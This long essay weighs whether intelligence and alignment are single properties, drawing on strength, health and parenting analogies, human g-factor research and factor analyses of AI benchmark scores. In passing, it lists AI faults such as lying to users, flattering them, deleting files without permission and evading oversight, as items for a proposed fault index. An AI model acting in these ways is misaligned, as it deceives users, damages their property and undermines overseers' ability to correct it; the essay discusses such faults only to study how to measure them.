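*There is no such thing as strength*, a parody posted on the forum LessWrong, takes common objections to the idea of intelligence, applies them to strength, and concludes that strength is a myth. It first objects that few people can define strength exactly. "The ability to lift heavy objects" leaves out pushing, throwing and walking a tightrope, and a definition that included them all would be long and ad hoc. Muscle mass can't define strength, because a muscular person with an injury may be weak. Dividing strength into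 arm strength and leg strength doesn't help either, because some people are good at arm-wrestling but bad at lifting. The parody also objects that people have used the idea of strength to oppress women as the "weaker sex".

The parody's author explained in the comments that each argument contains some truth, but that even together they would not show that strength is unreal. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that something doesn't exist because it is hard to define, but a much weaker one to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who argue that no one can place intelligence on a single scale without choosing arbitrary weights. If we replace "intelligence" with "strength" in their argument, the conclusion is not absurd, and Alexander accepts it in the case of Tyson and Schwarzenegger. One commenter similarly agreed with most of the parody's claims about strength and added that a "strength quotient"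 would throw away information.

Other commenters thought that real strength is less general than people assume. In comics, the Hulk is stronger than everyone at everything, but very large male powerlifters often do worse than tiny female weightlifters at the snatch, in which the lifter raises a barbell from the floor to overhead in one movement. The snatch takes a lot of skill, and powerlifters rarely train for it. The commenter who gave the powerlifting example still found it reasonable to say that he was much stronger than the average non-athlete, and that a champion powerlifter was much stronger than he was.

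A further objection is that force has a physical unit and intelligence has none. We can measure the torque that a muscle applies to a joint in several ways, all of which should agree, and in an ant or a zebra as well as a person. But each measurement covers only one movement, so comparing people's overall strength still requires deciding how much each movement counts. The more important difference is that we know the components of strength, while nobody has a comparable list of basic quantities for intelligence.

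### Is there a general factor of strength?

Researchers have tested whether different kinds of strength go together. Fleishman, Kremer and Shoup (1961), in *The Dimensions of Physical Fitness*, gave 30 physical tests to 201 recruits at a United States Navy training centre. They then used factor analysis, a method that finds which scores rise and fall together and summarizes many tests with a few dimensions, called factors. They concluded that there was no general strength factor, because the correlations were "not uniformly high". Instead they found three main factors:

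- dynamic strength, the ability to move or support one's own body repeatedly or for a long time, as in chin-ups
- static strength, the ability to exert the greatest possible force on an outside object for a moment, as in squeezing a grip meter
- explosive strength, the ability to release energy in a burst, as in jumping or sprinting

The three factors did not correspond to parts of the body. Static strength, for example, covered the hands, arms, back and legs. Heavier recruits tended to have more static strength but less dynamic strength, presumably because they had more muscle but also more body weight to lift.

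The published results also let us estimate the correlation between any two tests. It is about 0.61 for chin-ups and push-ups and about 0.53 for grip and a one-armed pull, but only 0.06 for chin-ups and grip. This is close to the situation in which Alexander said we should abandon the word "strength", at least if we measure arm strength by chin-ups.

However, Fleishman and colleagues' factor analysis included a step that keeps the factors uncorrelated, which guaranteed much of the independence they reported. Their paper also gives the results from before this step, in which the first factor was associated with better performance on all 30 tests and accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in scores. That is a general factor, though a fairly weak one. The recruits were also very similar to each other, with an average age of about 18 and all in their sixth week of basic training.

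In *Construct Validity of Physical Fitness Tests*, Vickers reanalysed results from 85 groups of people and allowed the factors to correlate. Three ways of measuring muscular strength (pushing or pulling against something that does not move, lifting weights, and lifting with the whole body) correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.85 and formed a single factor. All three are close to what Fleishman and colleagues called static strength. Muscular strength, power and muscular endurance, which roughly match the static, explosive and dynamic factors, correlated with one another at 0.45 to 0.69. But the correlation between muscular strength and the endurance of the heart and lungs was only 0.09. How much people can lift therefore helps predict how many push-ups they can do, but is almost no help in predicting how well they run long distances.

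Grip and leg strength would be a fairer comparison with the two parts of the SAT than the strength of two hands, which are mirror images of each other and take exactly the same test. Vickers's averages imply a correlation of about 0.47 between grip and a leg lift. This strengthens Alexander's case, because if "strength" is useful at that correlation, "intelligence" should be useful at the 0.72 found between the parts of the SAT. However, those parts are also very alike, since both are timed written exams that depend on reading. A fairer test of intelligence would compare mathematics with something more distant, such as finding one's way through an unfamiliar town.

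Grip may also be a poor choice of example. *Relationship between Dynamic and Isometric Strength, Power, Speed, and Average Propulsive Speed*, a study of recreational athletes, found that the chest press, not grip, was the best guide to a person's general strength. The correlations between kinds of strength varied widely and differed between men and women.

Strength is therefore a reasonable example of a useful summary. Scores on different strength tests correlate well enough for the word to be informative about most people, but they correlate less among people who are already similar, and some pairs of tests hardly correlate at all. The comparison with strength doesn't support the idea that general intelligence is a single scale.

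### Football, general performance and betterness

One reply to Alexander uses the example of a "football quotient", the total of a person's scores on tests of dribbling, shooting and other skills. Two players with the same total might be very different, and the tests might be unfair to goalkeepers, but we could still learn a lot from the quotient about who is good at football. It might even predict who is good at basketball.

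Suppose the test also has a written part on the rules. People's scores on the two parts would probably correlate, because people who play football tend to know the rules. But GPT-4, a leading language model when this reply appeared, would have excelled at the written part and been unable to take the physical one. A trained monkey might manage a few kicks but could not answer any of the questions. The correlation exists because nearly all people have a similar body and brain, including eyes, legs and a long-term memory, any of which an AI system can lack.

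The example is slightly unfair because it tests whether GPT-4 has a body. A paralysed football coach would get a similar result without being any less intelligent. The point about design is still good, and it supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubt that correlations between human abilities will hold for machines. Commenters on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post that raises the same doubt, argued about a similar "sports quotient". One thought it obviously existed, because a 150-pound person will beat a 500-pound person at tennis, sprinting, football and most other sports. Another replied that the heavier person would win at wrestling. Both can be right, because a correlation across many sports allows for exceptions.

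Fix (2021), in *Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist*, replaces "intelligence" with "performance". If a friend claimed to have done brilliantly on a test of "general performance", we would ask whether the friend had painted, done mathematics or played a video game. Somebody must have picked the tasks and added up the scores. Fix thinks that IQ scores come from the same process, and that only the mystique of the word "intelligence" stops us from noticing. He defines intelligence as computation and argues that no measure of it could be complete, because we can always invent another task, just as we can always make a sentence longer by adding "and then".

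Fix supports this with a simulation. He gives imaginary people random scores on up to 10,000 tasks and calls each person's average "intelligence". People vary widely on one task, but as he adds more, their strengths and weaknesses cancel out and their averages converge. He then makes the model more realistic by giving each task a correlation of 0.99 with the next one on the list, as multiplication might have with division. The averages still converge, so he concludes that we create "general intelligence" by measuring it.

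Tasks in the second model are much less correlated than they seem. Tasks 100 places apart on the list have a correlation of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and for tasks 1,000 places apart the correlation is practically zero. Most pairs of tasks are therefore practically unrelated, although Fix says that anyone who looked for a general factor in this model would find one. By the end of the list, averages vary only about 14% as much as scores on a single task.

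Suppose instead that every pair of tasks has the same correlation, *r*. The variance of the average over *n* tasks, as a fraction of the variance on one task, is then *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. If *r* is 0.5, this fraction never falls below 0.5, so the standard deviation of the averages is always at least 71% of the standard deviation on one task (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). Whether variation shrinks toward zero as tasks are added therefore depends on whether very different tasks are correlated, and we can't learn that from the simulation.

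Fix is right that the choice of tasks matters, but it may matter less as tests become broader. *Commenting on the “Great Debate”*, a paper on human abilities, agrees that what researchers put into a factor analysis largely determines what they get out. Researchers who use only a few tests often measure *g* badly, but estimates of *g* from different large sets of tests, suitably analysed, correlate almost perfectly. Even these large sets leave out some abilities, and a set that included cooking and dancing might produce something different.

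The economist Robin Hanson made a harsher comparison in "The Betterness Explosion", a 2011 blog post arguing against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself. People constantly make better cars and better tea, he wrote, but nobody expects to discover a powerful general theory of betterness that improves everything at once. Hanson thought a general theory of intelligence would be much the same, and doubted that it would add great power. Alexander defends the idea of rapid self-improvement with the analogy of a "strength explosion", in which only a strong person can open a box of steroids.

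Betterness is a poor comparison for intelligence. The same person or model can do mathematics, translate French and read a map, so we can find out whether systems that are better at one tend to be better at the others. We cannot do this for tea and cars, because no object is both.

"Better" is more like "aligned". A good knife is sharp and a good pillow is soft, so we need to know what a thing is for before we can say what makes it good. Alignment similarly depends on a target. A model aligned with an advertiser and a model aligned with a patient might have as little in common as the knife and the pillow.

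### Health

People often recognize health, like alignment, by what has not gone wrong. In the most widely discussed account of health, the 1977 paper "Health as a Theoretical Concept", the philosopher Christopher Boorse defined health as the absence of disease. On his account, the function of a body part is its usual contribution to survival and reproduction. Roughly, a person has a disease if some part performs its function less efficiently than is typical for people of the same sex and a similar age. A heart that would be normal at 80 might therefore be diseased at 20. With this rule, we can decide whether a newly discovered condition is a disease without needing a complete list of diseases.

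Boorse hoped that this would make health a matter of biological fact. Critics reply that biological facts do not determine which reference classes to use, an objection that the philosopher Elselijn Kingma developed in 2007. If we compared heavy drinkers only with other heavy drinkers, many damaged livers would count as healthy. We reject that comparison because we already consider the damage a disease. The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt proposed instead that people are healthy if they are able, in normal circumstances, to reach their vital goals, roughly those they need to reach for a minimally happy life. Applying this definition requires a judgment about what a minimally happy life is.

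Boorse's account would be hard to apply to AI. A language model's parts do not function to help it survive and reproduce, so we would have to define their functions by what somebody wants the model to do. That brings back the question of whose wishes count. We would also need a reference class. If it consisted of current models, and most of them flattered their users, flattery would count as normal rather than as a fault. Boorse faced a similar problem with tooth decay, which is so common that it might count as normal. He added a clause about damage caused by the environment to deal with it.

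The World Health Organization's constitution, which took effect in 1948, defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, "not merely the absence of disease or infirmity". Laukkonen and colleagues' "positive alignment" broadens alignment in much the same way. Both definitions make it harder to say who or what qualifies, and few people have ever met the WHO's standard of complete well-being.

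Despite these disputes, "health" is a useful summary. In 1997 Ellen Idler and Yael Benyamini reviewed 27 studies that asked people to rate their own general health. In nearly all of them, the answers helped predict who would die, even after the researchers accounted for specific illnesses and other risks. Doctors who treat older people also use a "frailty index", the proportion of problems on a long list that a patient has. Someone with 12 of 40 problems scores 0.3. Although the standard version can count poor hearing as much as heart disease, people with higher scores are considerably more likely to die soon.

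A similar index might work for AI models. Researchers could test for 40 faults, such as lying to users and deleting files without permission, and report what proportion a model had. Counting each fault equally would be arbitrary, but that would matter little if models with one fault usually had many others. The frailty index works because health problems accumulate together as people age. Researchers would have to test models to find out whether their faults also occur together.

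Almost everything counted in the frailty index is bad for the same person, the patient. An index of faults in AI models would not have this advantage, because what one person counts as a fault may protect someone else, as a refusal by Grok would have done. Two groups could therefore agree on all the test results and still want different lists of faults.

### Parenting and marriage

Some people compare alignment to raising children or staying happily married. Couples have to keep adjusting to each other, and parents to a growing child, so nobody expects research to solve marriage or parenting once and for all. On this view, it is also a mistake to talk about "solving alignment", because AI systems and the people who use them will both change, and alignment will need constant attention. Proponents sometimes call it a "wicked problem", a term that the planners Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber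 made famous in 1973 for social problems that have no definitive formulation and no point at which the work is finished.

This is plausible as advice, but it has little to do with whether alignment is one property. We also have to maintain the temperature of a house, but temperature is still a single scale. A proof stays proved without maintenance, yet mathematical ability may consist of many skills.

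The comparison does show that a claim about alignment should include a date. A model that suited its users last year may not suit them now, even if the company has not changed it, because users find new uses for it.

Alignment differs from good parenting and a good marriage in other ways. Good parents usually want their children to become independent and eventually to disagree with them, but Christiano's definition requires an AI to keep trying to do what its operator wants. A marriage in which only one partner always tried to do what the other wanted would not be a good one. AI developers can also make a thousand copies of a model, test each one in a different situation and then adjust the model directly. Parents can't do this with a child, so developers may be able to solve some problems that parents can only manage.

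### Testing a comparison

We should ask which population the correlations come from before relying on any of these comparisons. Suppose that grip strength and chin-ups are uncorrelated among young recruits and also among their grandmothers, but that the recruits average two standard deviations higher on both (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how much scores vary within a group). A study with equal numbers of recruits and grandmothers would find a correlation of 0.5, even though grip strength doesn't help predict which recruit can do more chin-ups.

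Some of Alexander's evidence has this form. He points out that people do better than chimps, cows and fish on both parts of the SAT, and that GPT-4 does better than GPT-2. These comparisons are between very different groups, like the one between the recruits and their grandmothers. They are good reason to call GPT-4 more intelligent than GPT-2, but they don't help much in comparing two leading models that came out in the same month.

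We also need to know whether the correlations hold in a new population. An excavator can lift far more than any person but cannot do a chin-up, so a strength test designed for people would give a meaningless result. Powerlifters are a less extreme example, because training has made them much better at some lifts than at others. AI models are a new population for any test designed for people. We could assume that a person who solved research-level mathematics problems could count the eggs in a photograph, but GPT-6 Astra often fails at this.

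Finally, we should ask whether a correlation has a known shared cause, because knowing the cause can help us predict where the correlation will hold. Testosterone makes muscles grow throughout the body, so we can expect a person who takes it to improve at many kinds of lifting. A broken finger weakens only one hand. We could not predict either result just from knowing that grip and leg strength are correlated. Alexander suggests that larger models and more training data play a role like testosterone's, improving performance on a wide range of tasks. For alignment, we would need to find a single cause that makes a model more honest, more careful with other people's files and less inclined to evade oversight.

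## What correlated test scores show about human intelligence

Hundreds of studies have confirmed Spearman's observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, because the correlations between tests are all positive. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) says it may be the most replicated result in psychology. It is also the main reason for thinking that general intelligence is one thing, at least in people.

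### From correlations to a general factor

In 1904 Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in several subjects with how well they could tell musical notes apart. The table shows some of the correlations he found. The last row comes from a factor analysis of the four measures in the table and two others, French and music.

| | Classics | English | Mathematics | Pitch discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
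| English | 0.78 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch discrimination | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Loading on the general factor | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

In Spearman's model, each score has a general part, which affects all the child's results, and a part specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with the general factor. If the specific parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. For classics and English, the product is 0.96 × 0.80, or 0.77, and the actual correlation was 0.78. For mathematics and pitch, the product is 0.50 and the actual correlation was 0.45. Factor analysis finds the loadings that most closely reproduce the whole table of correlations.

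Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in its scores (a measure of how much they differ between people) that the factor accounts for. The general factor accounts for 92% of the variance in classics but 45% in pitch discrimination. The average share across a set of tests is typically 40–60%, according to Krakauer.

Spearman's model was too simple, because some tests correlate more strongly than their loadings predict. In one Scottish sample, scores for copying patterns with blocks and reassembling cut-up pictures correlated at 0.58, while their loadings predicted 0.39. Psychologists now usually add several narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability. These factors also correlate with each other, and the general factor, *g*, summarizes those correlations.

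If every correlation in a table is positive, there must mathematically be a factor on which every test has a positive loading, so finding *g* is not a further discovery beyond the positive manifold. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi gets a similar factor from data about cars. Price, weight, width and engine size all rise together, so the leading factor roughly measures the car's size. It is also unsurprising for one factor to account for much of the variance. When Shalizi generated random tables of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average.

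### The same factor from different tests

A general factor would be of little interest if every set of tests produced a different one. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, tested whether this happens with 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and their family members. The participants took 42 tests from three batteries, assembled by different psychologists with different ideas about mental ability. One battery emphasized verbal knowledge and inductive reasoning, while another emphasized visual patterns. The general factors from the three batteries correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated the finding with five batteries.

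These are correlations between factors, which a statistical model estimates after setting aside measurement error and whatever is peculiar to each test. People's total scores on different IQ tests are less consistent, typically correlating at about 0.8, according to a blogger called Dalliard, in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*

Johnson and colleagues also stress that *g* accounts for perhaps half of the variation in mental ability. Some of the other half reflects narrower abilities, which different batteries can measure about as reliably as they measure *g*.

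### A single cause

Kovacs and Conway use an example to distinguish psychometric *g*, the statistical factor, from psychological *g*, its supposed cause. If John does better than most people on a vocabulary test, he will probably also do better than most at rotating shapes in his mind. Correlations between test scores support that prediction, but they don't support the claim that he used his general intelligence on both tests. Kovacs and Conway also point out that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but would not have *g*, because *g* describes differences between people.

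Besides Spearman's "mental energy", proposed causes of *g* include the speed of mental operations, brain size and how efficiently nerves transmit signals. Several of these correlate with *g*, but none accounts for most of it. The condition of the brain's white matter, which carries signals between regions, is one of the more promising candidates and explains about 10% of the variance in *g*.

Brain damage is the best evidence against a single ability that people use on every test. Damage in one place can impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, while damage elsewhere can do the reverse. This could not happen if people used the same ability for spatial and verbal tasks.

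The psychologist Arthur Jensen, the most prominent modern defender of *g*, explained how a single cause could be compatible with the evidence from brain damage. Two electric motors that run off the same battery both slow down as it runs low, but breaking one motor doesn't affect the other. Similarly, *g* might be a quality of the whole brain, such as its speed, rather than a part of it. Researchers still have to identify that cause.

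### Thomson's many small processes

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores could correlate without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 processes, all equally important and completely independent, so that being strong in one is no guide to being strong in another. Each test draws on some of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths. Test A uses 60 processes and test B uses 40. On average, 24 of B's 40 will also be among A's 60. The correlation is the number of shared processes divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

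24 / √(60 × 40) = √0.24 ≈ 0.49

This correlation is as strong as many between real tests. In general, two tests that use proportions *p* and *q* of the pool will correlate at about √*p* × √*q*. A general factor would produce the same pattern, with loadings of √0.6 (0.77) for test A and √0.4 (0.63) for test B.

Shalizi ran a larger version with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 imaginary people. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance, though the average over 1,000 repetitions was 29%. The scores from the 48% run also passed a standard check for whether a single factor was enough. He concedes that the model works too well, because real test scores fail that check and need several factors. Dividing the abilities into overlapping groups might solve this problem.

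On Thomson's theory, if all tests draw at random from the same pool, two tests from different batteries will overlap as much as two from the same battery, so the batteries will produce practically identical general factors. Dalliard argues that the theory predicts different factors for different batteries, contrary to what Johnson and colleagues found, but that prediction follows only if the batteries draw on different parts of the pool.

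Jensen's objections are harder to answer. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards must have many processes in common, yet the two tasks correlate less than vocabulary does with copying block patterns. A defender of Thomson could reply that vocabulary and block copying share more processes than they seem to, but this is circular unless we can identify the processes independently of the correlations. Brain damage is also a problem for Thomson's theory, which implies that destroying the processes behind one ability should weaken any ability that shares them.

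### Mutualism

Abilities might also become correlated because they help each other develop. For example, a better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, which in turn make better use of short-term memory. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, compare the mind to a lake. Some lakes have cleaner water, more fish and more kinds of plants than others, but biologists don't have to look for a single "lake factor" to explain this, because each of these things may support the others.

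In their model, a person has 16 mental processes that grow from almost nothing. Each has its own natural limit, *K*, and nobody's limits are correlated. But each process also raises the others slightly. When growth stops, the level *x* of process *i* is

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + 0.05 × (the sum of the other 15 levels)

In the solution to the 16 equations, each process's level is proportional to its own limit plus one fifth of the total of all 16 limits. Every level includes that same total, so the levels are correlated. In a simulation of 1,000 people, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the scores well. When van der Maas and colleagues removed the mutual help, the correlations fell to about zero.

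However, the total is not a single cause. One person may have a high total because of an unusually high limit on memory, and another because of an unusually high limit on language. When the links were strong within four groups of processes and weak between them, the simulation produced four narrower factors with a general factor above them, as real tests do. Removing the weak links between groups also removes the general factor.

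Some direct evidence supports mutualism. People with larger vocabularies tend to make greater gains in reasoning about abstract patterns, and people who reason better about abstract patterns tend to make greater gains in vocabulary. Training studies offer less support. Dalliard cites a review which found that practising working-memory tasks improved the practised skills in the short term but did not improve other abilities. A few weeks of practice may be too little to reproduce what happens over a childhood, but if memory helps other abilities grow, we might expect some effect.

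### Overlapping processes

Kovacs and Conway build on Thomson's idea that tests overlap. They think tests with very different content draw on many of the same executive processes, which people use to concentrate, resist distraction and keep a goal in mind. As evidence, they compare two kinds of memory test. Remembering a list of words mostly requires storage. Reading a series of sentences while remembering the last word of each also requires control of attention, and scores on this kind of test predict intelligence better.

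Executive processes act as a bottleneck. Someone who loses track of half the questions on any test, and gets those wrong, cannot score above 50% in vocabulary or geometry, however much they know. Someone who almost never loses track might get 95% in one and 40% in the other, depending on what they know. In Thomson's model the strengths add up, so a strong process can make up for a weak one. In process overlap theory, as *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains, strength in one executive process cannot make up for weakness in another.

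The bottleneck explains why people's worst performances on a task predict *g* better than their best ones. It also explains why tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability, which the simpler theories leave unexplained. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore think a profile of separate scores is especially useful for people with high IQs.

Kovacs and Conway argue that there are several executive processes and that no single one has to be involved in every test, so the theory does not bring back a single cause under another name. But they admit that psychologists still define these processes only in broad terms. If the processes all turned out to depend on one capacity, the theory would be much closer to Spearman's.

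### Is *g* a myth?

Shalizi does not deny that a general factor exists or that it describes test scores reasonably well, but he thinks it is a myth that this tells us anything more than that the scores are positively correlated. In his view, a cause inferred from factor analysis may be real, but the analysis is no evidence for it.

He also suspects that psychologists create the positive manifold themselves, because they accept a new test as an intelligence test only if it correlates well with the old ones.

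Dalliard replies convincingly to this second argument. The designers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery considered *g* a statistical artifact and set out to measure nine broad abilities, but the correlations between its 29 tests were all positive. So were all 861 correlations between the 42 tests that Johnson and colleagues used. Even the tasks that Jean Piaget devised to study how children's thinking develops have a strong general factor, although he had no interest in ranking children.

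Researchers still select tests to some extent, because they have to decide what counts as a mental test. Johnson and colleagues left out a test of aesthetic judgment because they thought it was not directly relevant to cognitive ability, and Dalliard excludes the skills of athletes and dancers as having little intellectual content.

Dalliard adds that the case for *g* also rests on evidence beyond the correlations between tests. In a large British study, *g* at age 11 explained about 59% of the variance in mathematics exam results five years later, and 18% even in art and design. Genes that affect one mental ability also tend to affect the others. But neither finding requires a single cause. Shalizi points out that if thousands of independent abilities were each heritable, their sum would be heritable too. He also guesses that an index combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would predict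 success in life better than IQ alone, though nobody would take that index for a cause. Genes that affect many abilities are better evidence of something shared, but they could work through several shared processes or through abilities that strengthen one another during development.

Shalizi's main argument therefore still holds, and Dalliard largely accepts it. He agrees that Thomson's theory and a single cause can explain the correlations equally well, but says that "Sampling does not disprove *g*." He argues that height is the sum of the lengths of many bones but is still a single dimension on which people differ.

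This is a good defence of *g* as a summary, but *g* is less like height than the comparison suggests. Bone lengths are all measured in centimetres, so we can add them without deciding how much weight to give each bone. Vocabulary and mental rotation have no common unit, so combining them requires a choice of weights. Factor analysis supplies weights, but they reflect how well each test correlates with the rest in a particular group of people, which may have little to do with how much each ability matters.

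### Separate abilities

If some mental abilities were completely independent, *g* would be a much worse summary. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone claimed to have found seven such abilities, including verbal comprehension, memory and reasoning. Other psychologists soon showed that the seven were correlated, and he later accepted that a general factor might explain the correlations. J. P. Guilford proposed as many as 160 abilities and reported that up to a quarter of the correlations between his tests were indistinguishable from zero. But he had mostly tested university students, whose abilities vary less than other people's. When a reanalysis corrected for this, all the correlations were positive.

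Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences includes linguistic, spatial, musical and bodily intelligence. Psychologists have been able to test some of these, and several correlate with each other. Gardner attributes this to the tests, which he says all require language and logic. That may explain some of the correlation, but simple reaction times also correlate with IQ, and measuring them requires very little language or logic. His theory is easiest to defend for abilities that people don't usually call intelligence, such as a dancer's skills.

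Thurstone and Gardner were right that people have distinct abilities, but wrong that those abilities are independent. In the Woodcock-Johnson battery, *g* accounted for 59% of the variance the tests shared, and nine narrower factors accounted for the other 41%. The weakest correlation, between remembering words and recognizing incomplete pictures, was 0.05, so a positive manifold can include pairs of abilities that are practically unrelated.

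### Which reading fits people?

The evidence supports *g* as a useful summary, and a better one than strength. It also fits the idea of a family of properties, since the abilities are distinct and tend to occur together, and brain damage can impair some while sparing others. Kovacs and Conway compare *g* to socioeconomic status. People have high status because of their incomes and university degrees, not the other way around. Whether *g* is like this is unsettled. A single cause could still explain the correlations, but the correlations alone give no reason to prefer that explanation.

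Human test scores support a partial ranking of people, but not a single scale. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve. If we pick two people at random, the one who does better on the first test has a two-in-three chance of doing better on the second. With ten tests that all correlate at 0.5, one person will beat the other on every test in 2 out of 11 pairs, compared with 1 in 512 if the tests were independent. In most pairs, though, who ranks higher depends on how the tests are weighted.

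Even in people, different abilities can change separately over time, so correlated test scores don't show that these abilities must go together. Average scores on tests of abstract reasoning have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only two or three points in half a century. Someone who knew only that these abilities were correlated within a generation would have expected them to rise together.

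A non-human system may also lack whatever makes human abilities correlate. Each theory relies on some feature of people, such as the speed of their neurons, the mental processes that different tests share, the way abilities develop in childhood or the limits of attention. A pocket calculator, for example, is good at arithmetic but has no verbal ability. A more complicated machine might have some of these human features, or something else might link its abilities, so correlations between AI models' scores need their own explanation.

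## What correlated test scores show about AI models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They find a positive manifold, meaning that scores on different benchmarks correlate positively, and usually a general factor that accounts for more of the variance than *g* does in people. The cause of this factor is harder to identify, because a model has no genes or childhood and its developers chose most of what it learned.

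### A general factor in models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models. Many were slight variations of one another, so they weren't independent data points. The researchers used a clustering program to remove near-duplicates, then dropped models that had similar names and the same number of parameters (adjustable numbers). This left 591 models with scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing.

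The scores were positively correlated, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) gives the factor's average loading as 0.81, which squares to about the same figure. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on the factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence, because a model might score well because it has learned a lot rather than because it is good at new problems.

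Krakauer used fewer models but followed them over time. His table covers 39 major models released between February 2019 and December 2025, and 14 benchmarks. More than half of it is empty. He gives the coverage as 42%, although 246 scores in 546 cells is 45%. Only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks in his main analysis:

- MMLU, exam questions on many academic subjects
- GSM8K, school-level mathematics problems
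- MATH, competition mathematics
- HumanEval, short programming exercises
- GPQA Diamond, very difficult science questions

He used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that finds whichever weighted total of the scores varies the most. That total, called the first component, accounted for 90% of the variance in the five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% typical of human tests.

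The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the first component's share is higher when there are fewer tests, even if the tests are equally correlated. If every pair of *k* tests correlates at *r*, that share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. When *r* is 0.5, it is 60% for five tests but 51% for 42. Krakauer's 90% still implies an average correlation of nearly 0.9, far higher than in most human studies. But his models range from Llama 2 to much stronger systems released more than a year later, and a wide range of ability raises correlations. A psychologist who tested six-year-olds and adults together would also find very high correlations.

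Other recent studies used more models and found much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that the first component accounted for 79% of the variance on 12 benchmarks. Some of the 96 entries in that sample were the same model set to reason for different lengths of time.

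High correlations can also mean that the tests are too alike, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* interprets its own result partly this way. An earlier study of 29 models by Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.51 and 0.43, so a general factor is still possible. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to sets of tests that do not cover enough abilities. A single factor also does not always dominate. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), one factor explained only 47% of the variance across eight safety benchmarks.

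The most obvious gap in these studies is vision, so they provide little evidence about whether a model that is good at mathematics is also good at interpreting images. Krakauer's five benchmarks and Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests use only text. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because requiring it would have reduced the sample from 96 to at most 66.

### How much is due to release dates?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. But newer models are better at nearly everything, which makes any two benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI warns that some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

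To remove the effect of release date, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. With the trend removed, all ten correlations between the five benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component accounted for 77% of the variance. A model that is good for its age at competition mathematics therefore tends to be good for its age at programming too.

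Zhu made a similar adjustment, but measured the first factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common, which fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. When Zhu counted each model only once, the fall was 24 points. Zhu also reports that Kearns adjusted a different set of scores for model size instead of date, and that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

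The general factor therefore shrinks but does not disappear. How much it shrinks matters when comparing two models released in the same month, because their release dates give no reason to expect either to be better.

Zhu also tested whether a general score is a useful summary. For each of four benchmarks based on paid work or multi-step computer tasks, he tried to predict models' scores from their results on the other 11. Release date and scale alone explained 46% of the variance, the average of the 11 explained 77%, and three factors used in place of the average explained 81%. The three factors did slightly better than the average with the simpler prediction methods, which worked best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The average therefore provides most of the predictive accuracy, although some of that accuracy comes from comparing old models with new ones.

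A single general ability may explain results less well outside standard benchmarks. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, with their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles did not reliably do better in the votes. Because people may vote for a pleasant tone as well as a correct answer, this result is only weak evidence against a general ability, but it is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its puzzle scores.

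### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, using every benchmark except GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

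He argues that the general factor peaked when every developer was taking the same approach, using larger models and more data, and that it declined as some of them specialized, for instance in models that reason at length before they answer.

The 64% figure is almost worthless as evidence because it comes from only four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores on each benchmark to see what chance alone would produce. With seven models, the first component of the shuffled scores reached 64% about one time in 20, and with four models it would do so much more often. He accepts that his result for the last period is only descriptive.

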